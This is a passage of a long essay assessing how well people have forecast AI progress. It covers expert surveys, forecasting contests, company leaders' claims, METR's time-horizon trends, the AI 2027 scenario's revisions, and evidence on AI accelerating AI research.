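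Adamczewski recommends combining the HLMI and FAOL answers, which gives an even chance by 2073. He would rather report a range, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Even that range hides most of the disagreement. A quarter of respondents gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. Combining the two inconsistent answers stops writers from choosing the one they prefer, though it does not make either one right. Of the seven articles Adamczewski found that quoted one of the survey's dates, six gave only the earlier one.

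Members of the public are even more sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the risk that AI would cause human extinction. Those who had first seen examples of very unlikely events gave estimates almost a million times lower than those who had not.

### The mathematics forecasts

Researchers made one of their largest measurable errors about mathematics. In December 2024, the same research group, AI Impacts, ran another survey, reported in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Todd, the respondents' median date for AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem, or another long-standing unsolved problem of the same rank, was about 2054. The Millennium Prize problems are seven questions for which a foundation offered $1 million each in 2000. A year earlier the median had been about 2050, so researchers had become slightly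 more pessimistic.

In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid motion. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

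The researchers' median forecast, made less than two years earlier, was therefore about 28 years too late. The error is slightly larger under the survey's definition, which counted a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it tried. By that definition, this task was arguably feasible by late 2025.

Other groups did better but still expected a long wait. The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since 2025. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gives a 60% chance that AI will solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. That is about 6% a year if the chance is the same in each of the 15 years. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, gave 7% by the end of 2027.

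Panelists who gave high odds often cited reports that Google DeepMind and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems. Those who gave low odds mostly ignored these reports or dismissed them as corporate publicity. Todd names Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, among the few who predicted the progress in mathematics. When Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it “pure fantasy”.

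### Contests with answers

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, paid for a contest in which experienced forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for testing AI systems. They assigned probabilities to the full range of possible scores for June of each of the next four years. Steinhardt published the first results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022).

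| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice exams | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognizing actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognizing images altered to fool the program | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH result was far above the range forecasters had thought likely. They also underestimated performance on MMLU but overestimated it on the altered images, so they were not simply pessimistic about AI in general.

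Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023. In *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (2023), he ranked the users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, slightly ahead of himself. AI experts from another contest came next, followed by superforecasters and then the forecasters he had originally paid. The comparison is slightly unfair to that last group because its forecasts were made a year earlier.

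Metaculus had also run a larger tournament on AI progress, which Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. Its 111 questions had deadlines from six months to more than four years away. Javier Prieto reported in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) that 69 had clear answers by June 2023. More than a third of the questions could not yet be scored, even though the question writers were paid and the deadlines were fairly short.

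The experts in Steinhardt's comparison came from the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts alone, then argued in teams and revised their answers. Most questions were about disasters before 2100, but some had deadlines within a few years. The institute scored the forecasts on these shorter-term questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025).

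Superforecasters gave the actual results on three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad an average chance of 9.7%, while experts gave them 24.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Vox's *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025) says in its headline that “they were all wrong”. That is fair, since both groups had thought the gold-medal result very unlikely, although the experts came closer.

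Participants who did well on the short-term questions did not differ noticeably from the others in their views on the risk of extinction from AI. The median superforecaster put that risk at 0.38% by 2100, and the median AI expert at 3%. The contest results are therefore little help in judging which of these long-range estimates is better.

### A panel result that changed its meaning

LEAP regularly asks new questions of more than 300 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. One early question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

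A commenter objected that this misreported the result. The question had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 23% for the rapid scenario. The criticism is correct, because the 23% is an estimate of the panel's future opinion.

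The panel's later forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), another name for roughly human-level AI, also needs careful reading because its date is conditional. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a system that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all desk-based work for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they would, the median expert gave even odds that they would agree by 2050. Someone who gave both answers would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, so their overall even-odds date would be later than 2050.

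### One year of forecasts

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran a survey of forecasts for the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people took part between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, and some benchmark scores jumped. Epoch AI later compared the forecasts with the results.

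| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
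| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters did much better on mathematics than Steinhardt's. They may have benefited from seeing o3's score, and they were an unusual group. The AI Digest had recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter. Half expected HLMI by 2030, 17 years before the pooled date in the 2023 survey. But these people forecast the year's results about as well as those who expected HLMI later. As in the extinction-risk tournament, short-term accuracy did not show which long-range view was best.

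Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings for several kinds of risk. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomous behavior, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. The median forecasts had an average Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to every question. Three questions are too few to measure skill, but they show that people who predicted benchmark scores well could still misjudge what the models' abilities made possible.

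### Which group did best?

In Todd's comparison, company leaders were the most accurate, followed by AI experts, and then by superforecasters and the general public. His own forecasts for the LEAP panel were higher than average, yet he expected a score of 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best system had reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he expected 23% at the end of 2026, but the best score was already 53% at the end of 2025.

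The experts also beat the superforecasters in both comparisons that used the 2022 tournament, so the difference between them is probably real for questions about AI. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on politics and world events, where it is usually right to assume that things will stay much the same, but that assumption produces bad forecasts when scores can triple in a year.

The high rank of the company leaders is weaker evidence. AI progressed unusually fast in this period, so anyone who always gives high forecasts would have done well. Between 1957 and 1970, people with the highest forecasts did worst. Company leaders know about models the public hasn't seen, but they also need to attract investors and staff, and both the knowledge and the need would raise their forecasts. To separate knowledge from enthusiasm, someone would have to compare the groups in a slow period as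 well.

### Company leaders' dates

The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) scores well-known public claims. By August 15, it had settled five of its twelve claims. Only the prediction that an AI system would win Olympiad gold by 2025 was right. The other four, by Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, are in the first four rows below.

| Who and when | Claim | Position in late 2026 |
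|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, then at Google, 2016 | Deep learning will beat radiologists within five years, so hospitals should stop training them | Wrong |
| Elon Musk, xAI, 2024 | AI will be smarter than any person by the end of 2025 | Wrong |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, January 2025 | AI agents may join the workforce in 2025 and change what companies produce | Marked wrong, but partly true in programming |
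| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | Wrong date |
| Amodei, May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years | Open until 2030 |
| Altman, June 2025 | Systems that can find new insights will probably arrive in 2026 | Right |

One success in five is a poor record, but the site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, which tend to be extreme. For less extreme ones, Todd suggests a correction based on the pattern that what company leaders said would happen in six months usually took six to 18. Amodei's claim about code fits that pattern fairly well for the leading AI companies, where AI now writes most of the code, but not for software companies in general. Musk's claim doesn't fit, because AI systems in late 2026 still can't do everything that people can.

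Few company leaders have published a long-range forecast that is precise enough to score. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, is an exception, though it is too early to score his. At the end of 2011 he gave 2028 as his mean date for human-level AI, 12 years earlier than the median date in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

### Abilities, sales and the economy

The size and even the direction of the error in AI forecasts depended on what people were predicting. Most forecasts of test scores were too low, while forecasts of AI use were closer. Todd reports that most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, when the actual figure was 5.7%.

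Revenue forecasts were much too low. In the AI Digest survey, this was partly because the organizers gave respondents an outdated starting total of $4.7 billion, which included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4-fold, and the same growth from the correct figure would have given about $22 billion. The old figure accounts for roughly 40% of the $14.4 billion shortfall. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold. Superforecasters later underestimated revenue too. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

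Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by 2026. This is compatible with the surprise about revenue, because $100 billion would be only about 0.3% of the US economy even if Americans had paid all of it. The AI Digest's respondents also overestimated how much the public would worry. They expected the share of Americans who named technology as the country's biggest problem to grow about fivefold in a year, but it grew by about half.

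Hinton's claim about radiologists combined a forecast about what programs would be able to do with a forecast about employment. Programs did become good at reading some kinds of scan, but radiologists also decide which scans to order, examine unusual cases and are responsible for their mistakes. A forecaster could have predicted the programs' accuracy exactly and still been wrong about the need for new radiologists.

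### Why so many forecasts were too low

Todd gives two main reasons for his own errors. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the previous year's faster progress would continue or slow to the earlier trend. He often chose a number halfway between what the two trends implied, and the faster progress continued. This was a sensible way to hedge, and it would have worked well if the acceleration had been temporary.

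He also misread percentage scores. A rise from 2% to 4% looks tiny, but it means that a model solves twice as many problems. Near the middle of the scale, an improvement of the same size adds many more points. Researchers allow for this by converting a score p into log-odds:

log(p / (1 − p)).

On FrontierMath, the choice of scale can change a forecast substantially. The best score rose from 2% in late 2024 to about 40% a year later. Adding another 38 points a year gives a forecast of about 69% for September 2026. Extending the same trend in log-odds gives about 90%, close to the actual 94%. But the log-odds forecast is sensitive to the starting point. It drops to 54% if the trend starts from o3's 24%, which OpenAI announced only weeks after the 2% figure.

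Anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number seen, probably lowered the revenue forecasts. It can't explain every error, because some respondents also used an old score for the software benchmark, and the median forecast there was still too high. Epoch AI found that some people forecasting the security benchmark hadn't extrapolated the existing trend at all. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that might worry regulators.

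In mathematics, Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new proofs. Many researchers probably assumed the same. The assumption was reasonable for people, since most students who win mathematics competitions never prove a famous theorem. By the end of 2025 Todd had corrected his two main mistakes, and he says his forecasts have been more accurate since.

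### What RAND recommends

RAND, which ran the 1964 Delphi survey, reviewed the methods again in 2026. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved toward earlier dates. They regard this agreement as stronger evidence than any single method. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because the people behind all these methods had watched the same new models come out.

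They make eight recommendations, three about using forecasts and five about improving them:

- Prepare for several plausible scenarios instead of planning around one date.
- Decide in advance which events should trigger a change of plan, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own.
- Ask how a particular decision would change the forecast.
- Pay for a wider range of methods, and include historians, economists and cognitive scientists.
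- Have independent researchers test the most influential models.
- Keep creating new AI tests outside the companies, with some questions kept secret.
- Track several indicators continuously, because yearly reports may be too slow.
- Have AI companies measure how much of their own research AI is doing.

The contests give the most support to the advice about triggers. People forecast most benchmarks fairly well one year ahead in 2025, while the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved by 13 years between two surveys. A government that revises its plans when a specified event happens depends much less on the long-range date. The advice to ask about the effects of decisions is harder to follow because it multiplies the number of questions, and skilled teams are slow and expensive.

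### Can AI forecasters help?

AI systems could answer large numbers of questions cheaply, and on ordinary forecasting questions they are now about as good as professionals. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters from Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which chance could easily explain. Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. A team of all 274 AI systems did worse than the team of ten, trailing the professionals by about 12 points.

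Other evidence points the same way, although some of it comes from people with an interest in the result. In 2025, de Neufville, who works with a company that sells AI forecasts, argued that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He reports that in July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found AI agents statistically indistinguishable from skilled forecasters on its own benchmark, ForecastBench. Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, disputes earlier headlines of this kind in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, and puts superforecasters almost 50% ahead on questions taken from prediction markets.

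These contests mostly ask about events within a few months, so they don't show that AI can forecast ten years ahead. Researchers can't easily test long-range forecasting on old questions either, because a model's training data may include what happened next. A model trained on human writing may also have learned the habits that made people underestimate AI.

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) lists conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash, as one of the main things still to test. Sarma and colleagues want decision-makers to ask this kind of question, but the forecasts are hard to score even afterward, because only one election result happens. For now, AI forecasters are most useful for updating forecasts on many short-term questions about AI, such as next year's benchmark scores and revenue, where people can check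 the answers soon enough to learn from them.

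## Extending trend lines

A forecaster can measure how fast AI is improving and assume the rate will hold, instead of asking people to predict a date. Most benchmarks are unsuitable for this because their scores stop at 100%, which the best models may approach within a year or two. In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, introduced a measure with no upper limit, called the time horizon. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long they take a skilled human.

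### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put together 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security. In a three-second task, the person or model picks the shell script from four file names. In an eight-hour one, they make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. METR paid experienced specialists to attempt most of the tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded. Each model then tried every task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its results:

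chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is h, the task length at which that chance is 50%.

OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and its o3 model, from April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. METR usually rounds this to seven months. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the doubling time was about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. By then the best public models had reached a horizon of 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

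According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a 27-hour horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long a model works alone, and models usually finish several times faster than people. The people METR timed were also new to each project, so they took longer than someone who already knew it would have.

### From a horizon to a date

If the horizon is now H₀, the target is H and the doubling time is D, the wait is

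D × log₂(H / H₀).

A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is log₂(2,000 / 27) ≈ 6.2 doublings from 27 hours. If doublings take 3.6 months, a model would reach it in about 22 months, in September 2028, or in about 43 months, in the middle of 2030, if they take seven.

| Target | Doublings from 27 hours | Wait at 3.6 months | Wait at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9 months | 18 months |
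| One working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 9.5 | 34 months | 67 months |

At the faster rate, making the target ten times as long delays the forecast date by only a year. The doubling time therefore matters more than the exact target, and a forecaster who chooses the wrong doubling time can be off by years. Kwa and colleagues' central forecast for a one-month horizon was mid-2029, almost two years later than the September 2027 date that the November 2026 figures give. They had warned that the date could come sooner, because the horizon seemed to be growing faster from 2024 on, and continuing that faster trend gave a date in 2027 or even late 2026.

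It is also unclear what a model with a one-year horizon could do. METR does not count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could split them up. Much of a person's work in a year consists of shorter tasks like these, so a model might do a large part of their job long before its horizon reaches 2,000 hours, or one working year. A single project that takes one person a year is much harder, and timing enough people on such projects to measure the horizon properly would be extremely expensive.

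### Changing the tasks

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) describes a revised set of 228 tasks, up from 170, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. The new tasks changed the estimates even for models that had not changed. The estimated time horizon fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because the tasks were different. Over 6.2 doublings, the shorter doubling time brings the projected date forward by seven months.

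The 31 longest tasks matter most for measuring the latest models, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), a forum user, reanalyzed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to see how much such uncertainty matters. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain, and a plausible error in all the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that would move the forecast date by only about four months.

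Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for AI than shorter ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Horizons may have grown quickly after 2023 only because models were moving through this easier range.

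The revised estimates do not support that explanation. From November 2023 to February 2025, the horizon doubled about every 3.8 months, from 3.6 minutes for a GPT-4 model to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It then doubled about every 3.7 months, reaching 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, well beyond the easy stretch. These are only three models, but the growth shows no sign of slowing after 30 minutes.

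### Asking for more reliability

Few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter than at 50%, though they grew at about the same speed. Requiring 80% success therefore delays any target by 2 to 2.6 doublings, or seven to nine months at the current rate.

METR does not publish a horizon for 99% success because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. The fitted curve gives a rough estimate. If a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, its 99% horizon is about 1/200 of its 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would then be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about eight minutes. Models would reach a horizon of one working year at 99% success about 28 months later than at 50%. The curve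 may be wrong at such extremes, but a forecaster who ignores the success rate can easily predict a date two years too early.

### Tasks that are easy to score

METR can score most of its tasks automatically, which is not true of most work. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or limited resources. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved about as fast on both.

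METR's November update added tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Epoch AI had already found that progress sped up on three of four measures, mostly in programming and mathematics. A computer can check answers in these subjects, so developers can use reinforcement learning to make models better at them. Epoch AI warns that progress in other abilities may not have sped up.

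The writer Ramez Naam thinks the difference is large enough to discredit many forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projections from METR's data with measurements published by OpenAI and Google of AI doing the companies' own work. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, it would delay the date by about five doublings, or 18 months at the current rate, without changing the trend. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections did. If that continues, METR's trend can't be used to predict when real work will be automated, though four months is a short period to judge from.

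Naam lists three objections from critics: his projections may use the wrong index, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and some real tasks are impossible. The last could matter a lot, because if 15% of requests are impossible for anyone, a model has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. The way people time the work could also explain part of the gap. When Kwa and colleagues tested METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers to fix them, so a task that takes a contractor a whole day might take an employee an hour.

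### AI 2027 and its revisions

In August 2021, before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story that gave no date for human-level AI. He expected costly models trained on text and images, popular but unreliable chatbots, and useful AI assistants by 2026. At least one advance came sooner than he expected. He predicted that AI would match expert players of the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero ranked in the top 10% of players in an online league in 2022.

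In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three others published the scenario *AI 2027*. In it, AI becomes better at programming than the best humans in March 2027, then speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence arrives by the end of the year. Kokotajlo thought 2027 was the single most likely year for human-level AI to arrive, but he put the chance of it arriving by 2028 at only 50%.

Many readers mistook the scenario's dates for the authors' median forecasts. Suppose someone gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 17% in 2028 and 13% in 2029, with smaller chances in each later year. The most likely year, or mode, is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029, when the chances add up to 50%. For an event that could happen soon or very late, the mode is usually earlier than the median.

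The group, now called the AI Futures Project, has also changed its milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The Superhuman AI Researcher milestone is more demanding and requires an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The table shows how two authors' forecasts changed.

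| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | March 2027 in the scenario | Median 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Median late 2029 | Median early 2032 |
| Early 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 | Median mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Even odds before 2029 | Later than Kokotajlo |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

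At first, AI progressed more slowly than in the scenario. In August 2025, tdo (2025) posted GPT-5's results in *tdko's Shortform*. Another forum user noted that GPT-5's time horizon at 80% success was 25 minutes, while the scenario's curve reached four hours by the end of the year. In December, the group published a new forecasting model with later dates, mainly because they assumed that AI would speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated.

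The group moved its dates earlier again a few months later. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons, including METR's revised tasks and the strong results of new models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, which by itself moves the forecast about six months earlier.

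In August 2026 the group gave less weight to time horizons, because nobody knew which horizon would mean that AI had automated coding. It relied more on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 and thought an Automated Coder would need an uplift of 20. He estimated that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 would take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date around May 2028. The new method hardly changed the group's forecasts.

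The largest change came less than three months later, when METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed and that AI itself had caused perhaps 80% of the increase. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI's contribution alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of an effect that large by November below 4%. All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every intellectual task before 2028.

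They checked the new date with several other methods, which gave medians between February 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because most of the methods start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data. If those are misleading, all the dates could be wrong in the same direction.

### When AI speeds up AI research

The date formula assumes that the doubling time stays the same. If AI helps researchers build better AI, each doubling may take less time than the last. When each takes r times as long as the one before, n doublings take

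D × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r).

If the length of tasks that AI models can complete starts at 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches a working year in about 22 months. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months but each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the same increase takes about 17 months. If progress gets harder and each doubling takes 10% longer than the one before, it takes 29 months. The last two assumptions start from the same doubling time, and a forecaster could hardly tell them apart using a few months of noisy data.

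The difference grows over longer periods. With r = 0.9, all future doublings together take no more than 3.6 / 0.1 = 36 months, so the horizon becomes infinite within three years. Kwa and colleagues note that an AI with fully general abilities could technically have an infinite horizon. But no real process can keep speeding up like this forever, and the formula can't show where the acceleration would stop.

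The best evidence about this feedback comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR see internal data on training, benchmark scores and staff interviews. METR estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and would not be surprised by any factor from 1.3 to 3. At the low end, AI's own contribution would be a factor of only about 1.2, which would have been much less surprising under the AI Futures Project's August model.

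Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The main public evidence is an internal version of Epoch AI's capability index. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepts METR's conclusion but says that the data from public models alone could also fit a single jump in 2026 with no lasting change in the rate.

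In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why AI has to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two to double overall progress. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute, and AI researchers mainly improve the algorithms. If algorithms and training compute each contribute half, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, researchers have to work 3² = 9 times as fast to triple the rate of algorithmic progress. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that researchers would have to work about 4 to 9 times as fast to double overall progress.

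Cotra then raises her estimate of the required speed-up to about 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12, which is consistent with her estimate, but people are poor judges of how much a tool helps them. The estimate also depends on the exponent assumed for labor. With Tadepalli's exponent of 0.55, tripling the rate of algorithmic progress takes a speed-up of 7.4, not 9. Cotra calculates that if the effect keeps compounding, superintelligence could arrive within a year, but she calls this a naive extrapolation.

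In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger offers another explanation for Anthropic's acceleration, which is that the company may have started large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If AI research assistants had caused the second change, one might expect the whole field to have sped up twice, to about four times its original rate, but each company sped up only once.

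METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration are redacted, so the public evidence cannot settle whether the cause is AI's contribution to AI research or a late start with reinforcement learning. Progress in 2027 could help distinguish the two, because a late start would raise the rate of progress once, while feedback from AI research should keep raising it.

Google DeepMind's experience supports the skeptics, at least up to October 2026, when the lab reported no significant speed-up in its own progress (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab's internal capability index had risen steadily, and DeepMind attributed its newest model's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment. In an interview published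 on November 29, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The October report is the stronger evidence because it includes measurements, but the situation may have changed since then.

### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

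In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, all measured on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would suggest a gradual slowdown.

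gw (2026), in a forum comment in *gw's Shortform*, offers an ordinary explanation for the break in the trend line, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. The break coincides with a model from about March 2026 that OpenAI's president had described in similar terms.

If gw is right, the steep line mostly shows the company catching up, and a forecaster should extend the average rate over the whole period. That rate was roughly 0.05 a year from 2022 to November 2026, about twice the old rate and a third of the new one. If AI research assistants caused the break, the steep line could continue or even get steeper. Both explanations could be partly true, and nine months of data is too little to separate them.

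Broader measures of ability did not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that in December METR researchers suggested, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. If so, a model could have a much lower loss without an equally large gain on tests that let it reason at length. For now, a sevenfold change in the rate of one measure is a poor reason to change forecasts of other measures by the same factor.

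### How far ahead trend lines have worked

Trend lines have a good record over one to two years. Extending o3's horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025 at METR's original doubling time of 207 days gives about 13 hours for November 2026. Kwa and colleagues also calculated a doubling time of 143 days from the 2024 models alone, which gives about 31 hours. The best public models reached 27 hours, about twice the forecast from the longer history and close to the one from 2024 alone. METR had changed the tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is approximate.

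In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra used the trend to forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of 15 to 40. By March, she had concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this was much too low (Cotra, 2026). The newly released Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, though the 95% confidence interval was 5.3 to 66. By November, the 27-hour result made her original forecast look very good. Her correction was reasonable in March, but she had reacted to one especially uncertain measurement.

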